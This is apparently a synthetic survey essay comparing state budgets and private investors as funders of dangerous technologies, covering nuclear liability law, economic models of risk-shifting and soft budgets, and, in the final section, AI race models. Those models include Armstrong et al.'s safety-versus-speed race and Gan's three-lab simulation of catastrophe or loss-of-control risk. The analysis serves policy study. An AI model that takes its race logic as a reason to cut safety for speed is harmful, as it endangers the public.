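# State Budgets and Private Investors as Drivers of Speed and Risk in Dangerous Technologies

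## How states and investors pay for dangerous technologies

States and private investors have paid for most of the technologies that can kill or injure people on a large scale. Legislatures and ministries paid for the atomic bomb and for the biological weapons of the Cold War. Shareholders, lenders and venture funds paid for much of the world's railway building, for most biotechnology companies and for the leading developers of artificial intelligence (AI). State appropriation is money that a legislature or government allots to a programme without expecting a financial return, while investor funding comes from people who do expect one. These cases can be compared to see whether the source of the money changes how fast the work goes, how much risk the builders take, what they keep secret and who answers for harm.

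A dangerous technology is one whose failure or misuse can harm many people outside the organisation that builds it. A reactor accident can contaminate the farms of people who had no part in the decision to build the reactor, whereas a mine collapse kills miners, who had some say in taking the job. Economists call such harm to outsiders an externality.

American courts often follow the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a summary of the common law, which has judges weigh six factors to decide whether an activity is "abnormally dangerous": a high degree of risk, the likely size of the harm, whether reasonable care can remove the risk, how common the activity is, whether it suits the place, and whether its value to the community outweighs its dangers. Whoever carries on such an activity is strictly liable, meaning they must pay for the harm it causes even if they took every care. Sykes (2007), in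 *Strict Liability versus Negligence in Indiana Harbor*, describes a case in which judges reached opposite results using these factors. In 1979 a railway tank car near Chicago leaked about four thousand gallons of acrylonitrile, a toxic and flammable chemical. The trial court found the shipment abnormally dangerous, but on appeal Judge Richard Posner applied the same six factors and found that it was not. Sykes thinks the appeal was decided sensibly but doubts that the factors are a good guide to when strict liability makes sense.

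AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the state's law on the most capable AI models from an archive of AI legislation, defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. This gives a usable threshold for "many people". But the law also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, and a comparison of states with investors has to drop that exclusion because otherwise the definition would leave out the government side.

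### From budget request to audit

The best-documented state funding process is that of the United States, which is slow by design. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Executive Budget Process* (2025), work on the President's budget begins about 18 months before the fiscal year it covers. Agencies draft requests and usually submit them in September to the Office of Management and Budget, the President's budget staff, whose examiners cut or alter them. Agencies may appeal these changes. The President then sends a single proposal by the first Monday in February to Congress, which need not adopt any of it.

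*The Appropriations Process* (Saturno and Lynch, 2022) describes the next stage, in which twelve subcommittees in each chamber question officials and draft the spending bills. The resulting acts set the amount, purpose and period of the funding, and the period is by custom a single fiscal year. With narrow exceptions, the executive branch must spend exactly that amount, and only for that purpose. OMB then releases the money in portions, generally by quarter or by project, and the agency commits it by hiring staff and signing contracts. On this calendar, an idea that an agency has in the spring of 2026 gets its first money in October 2027. Congress can shorten the wait with a supplemental appropriation, which it typically passes for natural disasters and urgent military operations.

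Congress can stop the work by refusing to fund it. The President can delay spending or propose that Congress cancel it. A contracting officer can end all or part of a contract "in the Government's interest", without alleging any fault. The contractor then recovers its costs and a profit on work already done, but generally no profit on the rest. The Congressional Research Service's *Terminating Contracts for the Government's Convenience* (2015) traces the power to end contracts this way to the aftermath of the Civil War, when the Navy suspended orders for equipment it no longer needed and the Supreme Court upheld the decision. FAR's *Subpart 49.5* (2026), part of the federal purchasing rules, still requires contracting officers to include clauses granting this power in their contracts.

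Congress has limited control over how agencies spend money. It mostly votes lump sums, and agencies may shift money between programmes inside one account unless a statute forbids it. Agency heads must report overspending to the President, Congress and the Comptroller General, who runs Congress's audit office, but an agency can build something unsafe without overspending. The executive can also make spending harder to audit. In March 2025 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) took down the website where it published its releases of funds, saying the documents may contain sensitive information. The audit office objected that they are legally binding decisions. OMB restored the site in August 2025, after federal courts ordered it to.

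When a state funds a dangerous technology, hardly anyone earns a financial return from finishing early. Officials gain standing and the armed forces gain a weapon. A contractor may well prefer the work to continue, since finishing early ends its future profit. Annual funding gives an agency a reason to commit money before it lapses, but not a reason to finish the project. If there is an accident, the people harmed and taxpayers bear the losses. Sovereign immunity, the rule that a state cannot be sued without its consent, may prevent the injured from suing at all.

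### From venture round to share price

A young company raises money in rounds, signing a new contract with its investors each time. Kaplan and Strömberg (2003), in *Financial Contracting Theory Meets the Real World*, found that venture capitalists bargain separately over rights to profits, board seats, votes and the proceeds if the company is wound up, and that they often make these rights conditional. An investor can therefore be entitled to less than half of the profits and still hold the deciding votes.

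Of investors' powers, board seats matter most for stopping or speeding the work. The board hires and dismisses the chief executive, approves large budget items, and can start a sale, a share issue or a liquidation, while investors' veto rights only let them block a transaction. Ewens and Malenko (2025), in *Board Dynamics Over the Startup Life Cycle*, followed the boards of 7,780 American start-ups from 2002 to 2017 and found that control shifts in a regular order from founders and executives to venture capitalists. At the first financing, founders and executives most often hold the majority (47% of firms). After the second, 36% of boards have no majority on either side, and independent directors can break ties. By the fourth, venture capitalists control 62% of boards. Smith (2005), in *The Exit Structure of Venture Capital*, found a compatible pattern in 367 companies, where early contracts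 lock investors in and later ones give them growing power over when and how to cash out.

Start-ups that need less money from investors tend to keep more control. Ewens and Malenko found that investors controlled 60% of start-ups first financed in 2003 after the second funding round, but only about 25% of those first financed in 2013, as capital became more plentiful. They also used the launch of Amazon's rented computing in 2006 as a natural experiment. In industries where it reduced the hardware start-ups had to buy, investor control became less likely than in other industries. This suggests that investors should take control sooner in a company that needs a reactor or a pilot plant than in one that needs laptops, but that is an extrapolation, because the sample covers venture-backed firms in general rather than makers of dangerous technologies.

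An initial public offering (IPO) is a company's first sale of shares on a stock exchange. It lets early investors sell their shares, and it replaces a handful of owners with thousands, most of whom never meet. Before the IPO, the simplest way for investors to stop a project is to refuse to fund the next round. Afterward, a single shareholder can do little to stop it except sell. If enough shareholders sell, the share price falls, raising new capital becomes more expensive and the directors' jobs become less secure. Lenders can also refuse to renew the company's loans.

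Nearly everyone involved in a venture-funded project gains financially if it finishes early. The fund has to return money to its backers within a fixed term, commonly about ten years, and founders and staff hold shares. The people with the most power to stop the work are therefore often those who gain most from finishing it. In a state programme, the legislators who can cut off the money do not profit from it themselves, though their districts may. Limited liability means that shareholders can lose only their stake after an accident, so victims or the state bear any damage that the company's assets and insurance cannot cover.

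### Mixed forms

Many dangerous technologies depend on both state support and private investment, and American nuclear power is an example. Private firms own most of the country's power reactors, but Congress limited their liability for accidents in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* says the cap helped encourage private investment. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), each site carries $500 million of private insurance. If the damage exceeds that, the owners of all 95 covered reactors owe up to $158.0 million per reactor, wherever the accident happened, or about $15.0 billion in total. With the insurance and a 5% surcharge, about $16.3 billion is available. The owners owe nothing beyond that, and Congress decides whether anyone pays for the remaining damage.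 The owners pay at most $24.7 million per reactor a year, so the full sum would take more than six years to arrive.

In exchange for the cap, owners must give up most of their legal defences after a severe release. Because they all share the second layer of the bill, each also has a financial interest in the others' safety. Supporters add that victims are assured of payment, perhaps faster than through ordinary lawsuits. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, insurers advanced living expenses to evacuated families and eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. Critics call the cap an unjustified subsidy, and for small reactors it could be large. Below 100 megawatts, total liability is capped at $560 million, and the federal government pays whatever the operator's insurance does not cover, up to that limit. A plant of six 77-megawatt units, as the company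 NuScale has designed, would need one policy of at most $74 million, leaving taxpayers to pay up to $486 million.

In the other arrangement, the state pays contractors to do the work. Firms and non-profit bodies run the Department of Energy's nuclear sites, and the department may cover their entire liability, up to $16.6 billion per incident. The public then bears the whole loss from an accident at a privately run site. The remaining deterrents are fines, which for non-profit operators cannot exceed the management fee under the contract, and criminal penalties for employees and directors who knowingly and willfully break nuclear safety rules.

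Électricité de France, the state-owned firm that runs France's reactors, sells electricity and borrows like a company, but a minister can replace its leadership. Its managers may expect the treasury to refinance a failing project, an expectation that economists call a soft budget constraint. After an accident, the treasury can lose money both as the firm's owner and by covering costs the firm can't pay.

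### What to compare

Four outcomes allow a comparison across these arrangements, and each has at least one measure that an outsider can observe.

- **Pace** is how quickly the builders get from money to a working system. The measure is the time between the first funds and the first working device. The Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the atomic bomb, needed about three years from 1942.
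- **Risk appetite** is how much chance of harming outsiders the builders accept for the sake of speed, profit or military advantage. Serious accidents or safety violations per unit of operation, for instance per reactor-year, give a rough reading. Accidents are rare enough for luck to swamp the figure, and violations depend on how hard the inspectors look.
- **Secrecy** is what the builders withhold. States use classification, secrecy backed by criminal penalties, and firms use trade-secret law. The measure is the number of days between an incident and the first report to anyone outside. California gives AI developers 15 days to tell a state office, or 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority where death or serious injury is imminent, but it exempts the 15-day reports from its public records law. Time to the regulator and time to the public therefore need separate counts.
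- **Accountability** is whether the people who took the decision, or their backers, bear its cost. The measure is the share of the damage that they pay. The Fukushima accident of 2011 involved three reactors and has cost more than $90 billion in damage to the public, according to press reports that the Congressional Research Service cites. American owners would owe at most $47.8 billion for a similar event, a little over half.

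The measures also distort one another. An organisation that hides its accidents will look careful, so a secretive builder's low accident rate is weak evidence of care.

### Why the comparison is hard

States tend to take on weapons, and investors tend to take on products. A raw comparison of state projects with private ones therefore mixes the effect of the money with the effect of the task. Let $Y^S$ be the outcome a project would have on state money, say its months to completion, and $Y^I$ the outcome the same project would have on investors' money. Nobody ever observes both. Writing $S$ for the projects that states in fact funded and $I$ for those that investors did, the visible gap splits into two parts:

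$$E[Y^S \mid S] - E[Y^I \mid I] = E[Y^S - Y^I \mid S] + \big(E[Y^I \mid S] - E[Y^I \mid I]\big)$$

The quantity of interest is $E[Y^S - Y^I \mid S]$, the effect of state money on the projects that states took up. The expression in the large brackets is selection bias, the amount by which the states' projects would have differed from the investors' projects even if investors had paid for both.

That bias is probably large for the atomic bomb. Martin and Halina, in *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project*, list what the project had besides state money. Half a century of physics had already settled the principles, the task was narrow, and success would be unmistakable. Refugees from Europe had gathered much of the world's expertise in one country, and the builders feared a German bomb. Martin and Halina argue that private AI development is driven by profit and has no such defined end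 point. They also note that in 1993 Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, a particle accelerator, when its cost had risen to $12 billion, which was less in real terms than the $2 billion the bomb had cost in the 1940s. The same government paid for both projects, but the war and the purpose differed, so a good part of the bomb's speed must have come from something other than state money.

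The political system is another confounder. The American process of budget request, hearing and vote has no close counterpart in a one-party state, where the same leaders may set the budget, run the programme and control the newspapers. Soviet and American programmes were both state-funded, but they differed in nearly everything that affects secrecy and accountability.

Liability law also affects which technologies private investors will fund. The Congressional Research Service describes the Price-Anderson limits on accident liability as crucial to establishing commercial nuclear power in the 1950s, and the industry still regards them as a precondition for any new American reactor. Investors entered the field after the state had agreed to limit their losses, so the record of private nuclear power reflects public backing as well as private money. The cleanest comparison of state and private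 owners should come from tasks that both perform at the same time under the same regulator, such as generating electricity from similar reactors. Even that comparison may be skewed, because governments choose which plants to sell and investors choose which to buy.

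## Economic theory of who gains from speed and who pays for accidents

Economists can avoid the selection problem in a theoretical model by holding a project fixed and changing only who pays for it. They have built such models mostly with prisons, banks and utilities in mind, so the results need some care when applied to reactors or bombs.

### Owners who can lose only their stake

Jensen and Meckling (1976) explained in *Agency costs and the theory of the firm* why limited liability draws owners towards gambles, a tendency economists call risk-shifting. They argued that nobody would lend $100 million to a firm whose owner had put in $10,000, because the owner would take risky bets, keeping most of the gains if they succeeded and leaving most of the losses to the lenders. They compared this to playing poker on borrowed money with little of one's own to lose.

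Suppose a firm owes its lenders 100 and must choose between a safe project that returns 110 and a gamble that returns 200 with probability 0.4 and otherwise nothing. The gamble is worse overall, since it returns 80 on average. But the safe project leaves the owners 10, while the gamble leaves them 100 four times in ten, or 40 on average. Write $S$ for the value of the owners' shares, $B$ for the value of the debt and $V$ for the value of the whole firm, with 1 for the safe project and 2 for the gamble. The owners' gain from gambling is then

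$$S_2 - S_1 = (B_1 - B_2) - (V_1 - V_2)$$

which here is 60 taken from the lenders less 30 that the gamble destroys, or 30.

Jensen and Meckling raised the main objection themselves. Lenders can see the temptation, so they lend less for the same promised repayment or use loan terms to restrict dividends and further borrowing. The owner bears the resulting cost and so has good reason to limit the temptation, for instance by commissioning audited accounts. These protections are imperfect, because complete safety would almost require lenders to run the firm. Still, limited liability moves the risk of unpaid debts to people who agreed to bear it and charged for it.

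Unlike a company's lenders, the neighbours of its chemical plant have not signed an agreement with it. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, studied injurers who owe their victims more than they own. Someone with $30,000 treats a legal bill of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000. In Shavell's other example, an electric utility with $100 million in assets may build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses, because it can't lose more than it has.

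In his model an injurer spends $x$ on care, which lowers the probability of an accident, $p(x)$. An accident costs the victims $\ell$. The best level of care for society minimises

$$x + p(x)\,\ell$$

An injurer who is indifferent to risk, must pay for every accident he causes, and owns only $y$, which is less than $\ell$, minimises $x + p(x)\,y$ instead. He spends too little on care, and if $y$ is small enough he spends nothing. He also takes up too many dangerous activities, because he goes ahead whenever his benefit exceeds $x + p(x)\,y$. Safety regulation can correct the lack of care but does little about the excess activity. A regulator can make the utility train its operators, but the utility still does not pay the full cost of the accidents expected even from a well-run reactor.

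The liability rule affects the size of the judgment-proof problem. Under strict liability, taking care only makes an injurer less likely to owe damages. Under a negligence rule, an injurer who takes the care the law requires owes nothing, so some injurers will take full care even though they own less than the harm they might cause. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* (MacMinn, 2002) showed that which rule produces more care depends on whether care costs money or, as Shavell assumed, only effort.

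Injurers with few assets have little reason to buy insurance. If someone with $30,000 bought a $100,000 policy, seven-tenths of the premium would cover losses they would never have to bear. The state can make insurance compulsory, but how much care the firm then takes depends on whether the insurer can observe its precautions. If the insurer can observe them and sets the premium accordingly, the firm takes proper care. If it can't, a fully insured firm has nothing left at risk, and in Shavell's model it takes no care at all. A utility worth $200 million that must carry a $1 billion policy might then skip inspections that it would have paid for to protect its own $200 million.

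Minimum asset requirements also have drawbacks. Shavell imagined a chemical plant that could cause millions of dollars of damage but whose expected damage was about $100,000. Requiring its operator to own $2 million would exclude firms willing to pay the $100,000. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, confirmed that both requirements can keep poorer firms out of worthwhile activities. In the 1986 article, he suspected that a combination of policies would work best. American nuclear power has such a combination, with compulsory insurance, a shared second layer of liability and a safety regulator.

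### Savings that the contract does not forbid

When a government pays for a service, it can hire employees to provide it or contract with a firm. Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Proper Scope of Government*, argued that the two would give the same result if the contract could cover everything. Real contracts can't, and whoever owns the facility decides what the contract leaves open. Their main example was prisons.

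A manager in their model can put effort $e$ into cutting costs, which saves $c(e)$ but lowers quality by $b(e)$, without breaking the contract. A private contractor can make the cut without asking anyone and keeps the saving. A public manager needs the government's approval and has to bargain over a share of the benefit. The government can also replace the manager and keep part of the idea, so let $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, be the share of the benefit that depends on this manager staying. Using primes for the effect of a little more effort, the three levels of cost-cutting satisfy

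$$\text{best for society:}\quad c'(e) - b'(e) = 1$$
$$\text{private contractor:}\quad c'(e) = 1$$
$$\text{public manager:}\quad \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\,\big(c'(e) - b'(e)\big) = 1$$

The contractor ignores the damage to quality, $b'(e)$, and cuts costs too much. The public manager counts the damage but receives at most half the net benefit, and so cuts too little. Both can also work on improving quality. The contractor does too little of this because he must share the gain with the government to get paid for it, and the public manager usually does even less. Private provision therefore always costs less in this model, but its quality may be higher or lower. Public provision is better when cost cuts do a lot of damage and there is little to gain from new ideas, or when public managers are about as inventive as contractors.

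Hart and his co-authors acknowledged that the evidence on prisons was thin. Private prisons were perhaps 10% cheaper per prisoner. A Tennessee state evaluation counted 214 injuries in a private prison over fifteen months, against 21 and 51 in two state prisons, though the prisons may have reported injuries differently. ESMOR won the contract for an immigration detention centre in New Jersey with a low bid and hired guards whose experience was in guarding warehouse goods. When a riot broke out in June 1995, the guards ran away and called the police from a pay phone.

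Much of safety is hard to put in a contract. A buyer can specify the thickness of a reactor's containment wall much more easily than the alertness of its night shift. Even so, public ownership does not suit every dangerous technology. Hart and his co-authors favoured private weapons makers, because a government can test a weapon against stated requirements and because invention matters so much in weapons design. They would keep the nuclear arsenal itself in public hands, because a private owner could withhold the weapons in an emergency, or threaten to use them, until the government paid. A government can dismiss a general it suspects of treason, but it might have to wait for a private owner to break the contract before acting.

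The model's weakest assumption is that the government acts in society's interest. When the three economists relaxed it, they found that a politician who takes bribes will privatise too much, while one who courts public-sector unions will privatise too little. An agency ordered to finish by a certain date also has a motive to cut safety, to save time rather than money. Competition is the usual answer to cost-cutting, and in the model it works when customers can judge quality and go elsewhere. It helps less with accidents, because a power station's customers are buying electricity and many of the people at risk are not its customers.

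### Why bad projects keep their funding

The Hungarian economist János Kornai described the soft budget constraint in 1979 and 1980, when he observed that socialist firms largely ignored losses. The usual explanations were political, such as governments' fear of unemployment. *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies* (Dewatripont and Maskin, 1995) offered an explanation that holds even if the financier cares only about profit.

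In their model, a good project takes one period and a poor one takes two, and each period costs 1. The entrepreneur knows which kind hers is, but the lender finds out only after spending the first 1. If a poor project returns 1.3 when complete, no lender would knowingly start it, because it costs 2. But once the first 1 is spent, spending another 1 brings back 1.3, so the lender continues. Entrepreneurs expect this and propose poor projects, because they gain from completing them.

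Now suppose each lender has only 1 to lend. To finish a poor project, the original lender must bring in a newcomer. The project's return depends partly on how closely the original lender supervises it, which the newcomer cannot see. Since the original lender must give up part of the return, he supervises less, and the return falls to, say, 0.9. The project is then no longer worth finishing, and entrepreneurs, knowing this, do not propose poor projects. The numbers are illustrative, but the result requires a return above 1 with a single lender and below 1 with several.

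A government that cared about everyone's welfare would do worse than a profit-seeking bank, because it would also count the entrepreneur's own benefit from finishing the project and so refinance even more readily. Dewatripont and Maskin also noted that a rescue is harder to agree on when there are more creditors.

The main objection to relying on this discipline is that it also deters some excellent slow projects, which look just like poor ones halfway through. If small lenders refuse to refinance anything unfinished, capable entrepreneurs will choose quick projects with modest returns. Dewatripont and Maskin showed that an economy can settle into having either small lenders and short projects or large lenders and long ones, and that everyone may be better off with the large lenders. They thought this might help explain why German and Japanese firms seemed to plan further ahead than American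 and British ones.

In this account, the number of financiers matters more than whether they are public or private. A start-up with one very rich backer can have a soft budget, and a ministry can have a harder one if its legislature is willing to cut its funding. Maskin (1996) wrote that Western economies were far less prone to soft budgets but "by no means immune". The model does not include accidents, so it does not show whether soft budgets make dangerous work safer. Secure funding can remove the pressure to hurry, but it can also keep a bad design going.

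### Spreading a loss over all taxpayers

Private investors usually want a higher expected return before they will accept more risk. In a 1970 article, reprinted as *Uncertainty and the Evaluation of Public Investment Decisions* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Robert Lind concluded that when the public bears the risk, "the government should ignore uncertainty in evaluating public investments" (quoted in Gardner 1979, *The Arrow-Lind Theorem in a Continuum Economy*). The reason is that a government can divide any one project's risk among a great many people, even if it does not own many projects whose gains and losses offset each other.

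Suppose $n$ taxpayers share an uncertain return $X$ equally, so that each holds $X/n$. If $A$ measures how much each dislikes risk, the amount they would all together pay to be rid of it is about

$$n \times \frac{A}{2}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{n^2} = \frac{A\,\mathrm{Var}(X)}{2n}$$

which shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows. Take a project that will gain or lose $100 million with equal probability. If 10,000 investors share it, each gains or loses $10,000, while 100 million taxpayers would each gain or lose $1. For people with $100,000 each and a moderate dislike of risk (a coefficient of relative risk aversion of 2), the investors would together pay about $10 million to avoid the risk, and the taxpayers about $1,000. A state can therefore reasonably fund ventures that a small group of investors would refuse. Shareholders who each hold small stakes in many companies can spread risk too,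 which narrows the state's advantage.

Spreading risk across taxpayers removes only the cost of uncertainty. If a project is likely to lose money on average, taxpayers still bear the full average loss. The result also requires the project's returns to be unrelated to taxpayers' other income. To guarantee this, Arrow and Lind assumed that the government taxes away all the benefits and compensates all the losses, which they admitted was unrealistic. *A Note on the Arrow-Lind Theorem* (Foldes and Rees, 1977) examined the result under a more realistic tax system. An irrigation scheme, for instance, raises farmers' incomes and therefore the tax they pay, an effect on public revenue that the simple version ignores.

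For dangerous technologies, the assumption about compensation matters most. A hundred million taxpayers can share the cost of treating people who fall ill after a radiation leak, though not the illness itself, and they share the cost only if the state agrees to pay. If it does not, the people living downwind bear the whole loss, and the theorem does not show whether they would have accepted the project.

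### A firm and an agency decide whether to rush

Suppose a firm can earn 20 more by rushing a project, but rushing raises the chance of a disaster costing 10,000 by 1.5 percentage points. The expected harm rises by $0.015 \times 10{,}000 = 150$, so rushing causes society a net loss of 130.

Now let the firm be worth 500, all of which it would lose in a disaster, and suppose it pays the 20 out to its owners straight away. Rushing raises their expected loss by $0.015 \times 500 = 7.5$, so they gain 12.5 on average and the firm rushes. It stops rushing once its stake, $W$, is large enough that

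$$0.015\,W > 20, \qquad W > 1{,}333$$

which is about 13% of the possible harm. But 1,333 is not a safe size in general. A firm worth 4,000 would rush for any gain above 60, when society would want it to hold back for anything below 150.

Borrowing changes little if lenders foresee the rush. If they had supplied 400 of the 500, the owners' own expected loss would be only 1.5, but the lenders would charge 6 to cover theirs, bringing the owners' total back to 7.5. The other 142.5 of the expected loss falls on the victims, who cannot charge for it in advance.

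The law can change the firm's decision without making the firm richer. Suppose that even a careful firm has a 3% chance of disaster, and that courts treat rushing as negligent. A careful firm then owes nothing after an accident, while a firm that rushes has a 4.5% chance of losing everything. Rushing raises its expected loss by 22.5, which is more than the 20 it would gain, so it does not rush. Full compulsory insurance can have the same effect, but only if the insurer notices the rush and raises the premium by 150.

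A government agency makes no profit, so it does not earn the 20. Suppose instead that its officials want to meet a deadline as much as the firm's owners want their 20. The agency is immune from suit and would pay no damages after a disaster, so its expected loss from rushing is zero and it rushes. A larger budget makes no difference, because none of that money is at stake. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, distinguish injurers who cannot pay from injurers whom nobody catches. An immune agency is closer to the second kind, since the treasury has the money but nobody can make it pay.

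Officials may still fear for their careers or programme. If they would lose something they value at 2,000 in a disaster, rushing gives them an average loss of 30, and they hold back. Their tipping point is 1,333, the same as the firm's, but it measures how much they would lose through disgrace rather than how much they hold in assets.

| Who decides | Gain from rushing | Own expected loss from rushing | Decision |
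|---|---|---|---|
| Society as a whole | 20 | 150 | Wait |
| Firm worth 500, strict liability | 20 | 7.5 | Rush |
| Firm worth 500, negligence rule, 3% baseline risk | 20 | 22.5 | Wait |
| Firm with full insurance, insurer sees the rush | 20 | 150 (higher premium) | Wait |
| Firm with full insurance, insurer does not see it | 20 | 0 | Rush |
| Immune agency with a deadline | 20 (as officials value it) | 0 | Rush |
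| Immune agency, disaster costs officials 2,000 | 20 (as officials value it) | 30 | Wait |

The example assumes only the officials want the deadline met. In wartime it may matter to the whole country, and if finishing early were worth more than 150 to the public, rushing would be the right choice.

### Where the predictions differ

State and private builders should behave alike whenever the people in charge gain from speed and would bear little of the harm from an accident. Under either kind of funding, builders are most likely to neglect precautions that no one can easily check. A rival who might finish first increases the gain from rushing, whether that gain is profit or national prestige.

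The firm and the agency should respond to different remedies. In the example, raising the firm's capital from 500 to 1,400 would stop it from rushing, and damages for negligence or a well-informed insurer could do the same. None of these affects an immune agency. To be deterred, its officials have to fear dismissal, the loss of their programme or a regulator that could shut them down. Waiving immunity would help only if the damages came out of the agency's own budget or hurt its officials in some other way, since taxpayers would otherwise pay.

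State and private programmes should also differ in pace. Agency officials may have no reason to hurry until someone sets them a deadline, so state programmes should be more uneven, hurried in a war or a crisis and slow at other times. A single state funder should be slower than a group of small investors to abandon a project that is going badly, but one very rich private backer may behave much as the state does.

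None of these models shows that either state or private money is safer overall. In the example, a firm worth 500 is more dangerous than an agency whose officials stand to lose 2,000, but a firm worth 5,000 is safer than an agency whose officials stand to lose nothing.

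## Models and experiments on technology races

A rival raises the price of caution. A firm working alone loses only time by being careful, while a firm in a race may lose the whole prize. Economists first modelled this with patents. Glenn Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, imagined firms that each make one investment in research. A larger investment makes an early discovery more likely, though the date remains partly luck, and the first firm to succeed takes everything. In simplified form, a firm that spends $x$ expects to gain

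$$\frac{h(x)}{r + a + h(x)}\,V - x$$

where $V$ is the prize, $h(x)$ is the rate at which its spending produces a discovery, $a$ is the combined rate of its rivals and $r$ is its discount rate, the rate at which later money loses value to it. More rivals mean a larger $a$ and a smaller chance of winning. Loury found that each firm then spends less, but the discovery still tends to come sooner because more firms are trying. He also found that firms spend more than society would want, since each counts the whole prize as its gain although part of that gain is a loss to its rivals.

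*Racing to the Precipice* (Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, 2016) adds the risk of disaster to the patent race, where the worst outcome is wasted research. In the model, teams of differing skill compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 and 1, the team with the highest skill minus safety wins, and the winner's system avoids disaster with probability $s$. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone, a safe win is worth 1 to the winner, and a rival's safe win is worth $1-e$. The enmity $e$ ranges from 0, where a team does not mind who wins, to 1, where it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

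Suppose two teams know each other's skill and one leads by $\Delta$. If the leader chooses safety $s$, the team behind can accept defeat and expect $s(1-e)$, or it can cut its own safety to just under $s-\Delta$, win, and expect about $s-\Delta$. It accepts defeat if

$$s(1-e) \ge s-\Delta, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad s \le \frac{\Delta}{e}$$

In Armstrong and his co-authors' model of a technology race, a leader with a lead of 0.3 and complete enmity between teams chooses a safety level of only 0.3, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster. Halving the enmity doubles the safety level to 0.6. They found that extra teams and extra enmity can both increase the danger, especially when cutting corners matters more than skill. To their surprise, the danger also rises as teams learn more about their own and one another's abilities.

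### Three labs and a shared catastrophe

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) models a race of this kind numerically. Three AI companies ("labs") each divide their computing power ("compute") among serving customers, research to make models more capable, and safety research. Safety research always gets 5%, so each lab chooses only the share for capability research, which stays fixed for the whole race. The race, which Gan calls the takeoff period, runs from a model that can automate machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Compute doubles every six months, and research speeds up as the models improve.

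The hazard is the monthly chance of a catastrophic failure or loss of control. Part of it comes from having a dangerous model in use, which adds risk every month, and the rest comes from training stronger models, which adds risk with every gain in capability. Safety knowledge reduces both. A slower lab reaches each level of capability knowing more about safety, but spends longer exposed at that level. Whether delay helps therefore depends on how much safety research adds to that knowledge. If it added nothing, neither the racing labs nor an industry-wide rule would slow development in Gan's calibration.

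A catastrophe at any of the three labs destroys the value of all of them. A lab that speeds up therefore endangers the other two businesses as well as its own, an effect Gan calls the hazard externality. It covers only the other labs' losses and leaves out the harm to everyone else.

Labs also compete for a commercial prize worth half of the industry's value at the end. Arriving early improves a lab's odds but doesn't guarantee a win, because customers can switch later. A one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 2.5, so being a year ahead of two tied rivals raises a lab's chance of winning from a third to 55%.

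Let $M$ be the value of a month, the amount by which one more month of delay reduces the cumulative hazard. If there are $N$ labs, $r$ is the monthly discount rate, $\kappa$ measures how much a head start helps and $\pi$ is the prize's share of industry value, the labs settle at a speed where

$$\text{common rule:}\quad M = r$$
$$\text{racing:}\quad M = Nr + \kappa(N-1)\pi$$

Under a common rule, all labs use the same research share, chosen to maximise their joint value. One of them wins the prize whatever the share, so the prize gives them no joint reason to hurry. With $r = 0.25\%$, $\kappa = 0.075$ and $\pi = 0.5$, labs under a common rule accept another month of delay if it cuts the hazard by at least 0.25 percentage points. Racing labs require a cut of at least 8.25 points, 33 times as much. Discounting accounts for 0.25 points of that, the hazard externality for 0.5 and the contest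 for 7.5.

| Three labs | Compute for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Racing without the hazard externality | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| Racing without the contest | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The 37-month figure comes from putting 3.1% into Gan's formula for arrival dates. The 69-month rule nearly stops capability research, and it loses most of its benefit if the labs can wait only one extra year.

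The contest's share of the danger depends on which force Gan removes first. Removing the contest first cuts the risk from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. Removing the hazard externality first cuts the risk to 33%, and the contest then accounts for only the remaining drop to 6%, or 39% of the gap. The two forces reinforce each other because a lab that counts only a third of the hazard responds three times as strongly to any gain from speed. Gan repeated the exercise with a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed.

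| Risk at full speed | Risk under a common rule | Contest's share of the gap, removed first | Contest's share, removed second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 5.8% | 91% | 39% | 65% |
| 25% | 3.8% | 69% | 20% | 44% |

All these inputs are illustrative, and Gan did not estimate them from data. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then assumed that racing labs put half of their compute into capability research, and set the strength of the contest to produce that share. The contest therefore plays a large role in the racing formula mostly because Gan assumed that the labs race this fast. If the risk at full speed is below about 11.8%, no contest can produce that share, because discounting and the hazard externality alone push labs above it. Surveys of AI researchers report median risks of 5 to 10%, though Gan's figure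 is conditional on a full-speed race and should be higher.

Restraint by one lab reduces risk far less than a rule for all labs. If a single lab adopts the 0.06% share, its rivals cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The risk falls to 57%, and this reduction is about a quarter of what the common rule would bring. Labs also partly offset extra safety work by doing more capability research. When Gan raised every lab's safety share from 5% to 25%, the labs raised capability research to 75% of compute, and the risk fell only to 53.6%. Gan therefore expects the White House accord of September 2026, which provides for safety audits but does not limit speed, to leave the race as fast as before.

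Publishing could slow the labs even without a rule requiring them to slow down. If every lab released its capability findings immediately, all would share one frontier, so none could get ahead and each would bear the full hazard of its own research. In practice, labs publish late and leave out some of their research, and what they publish also reaches foreign competitors, which the model does not include.

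### More rivals and hidden progress

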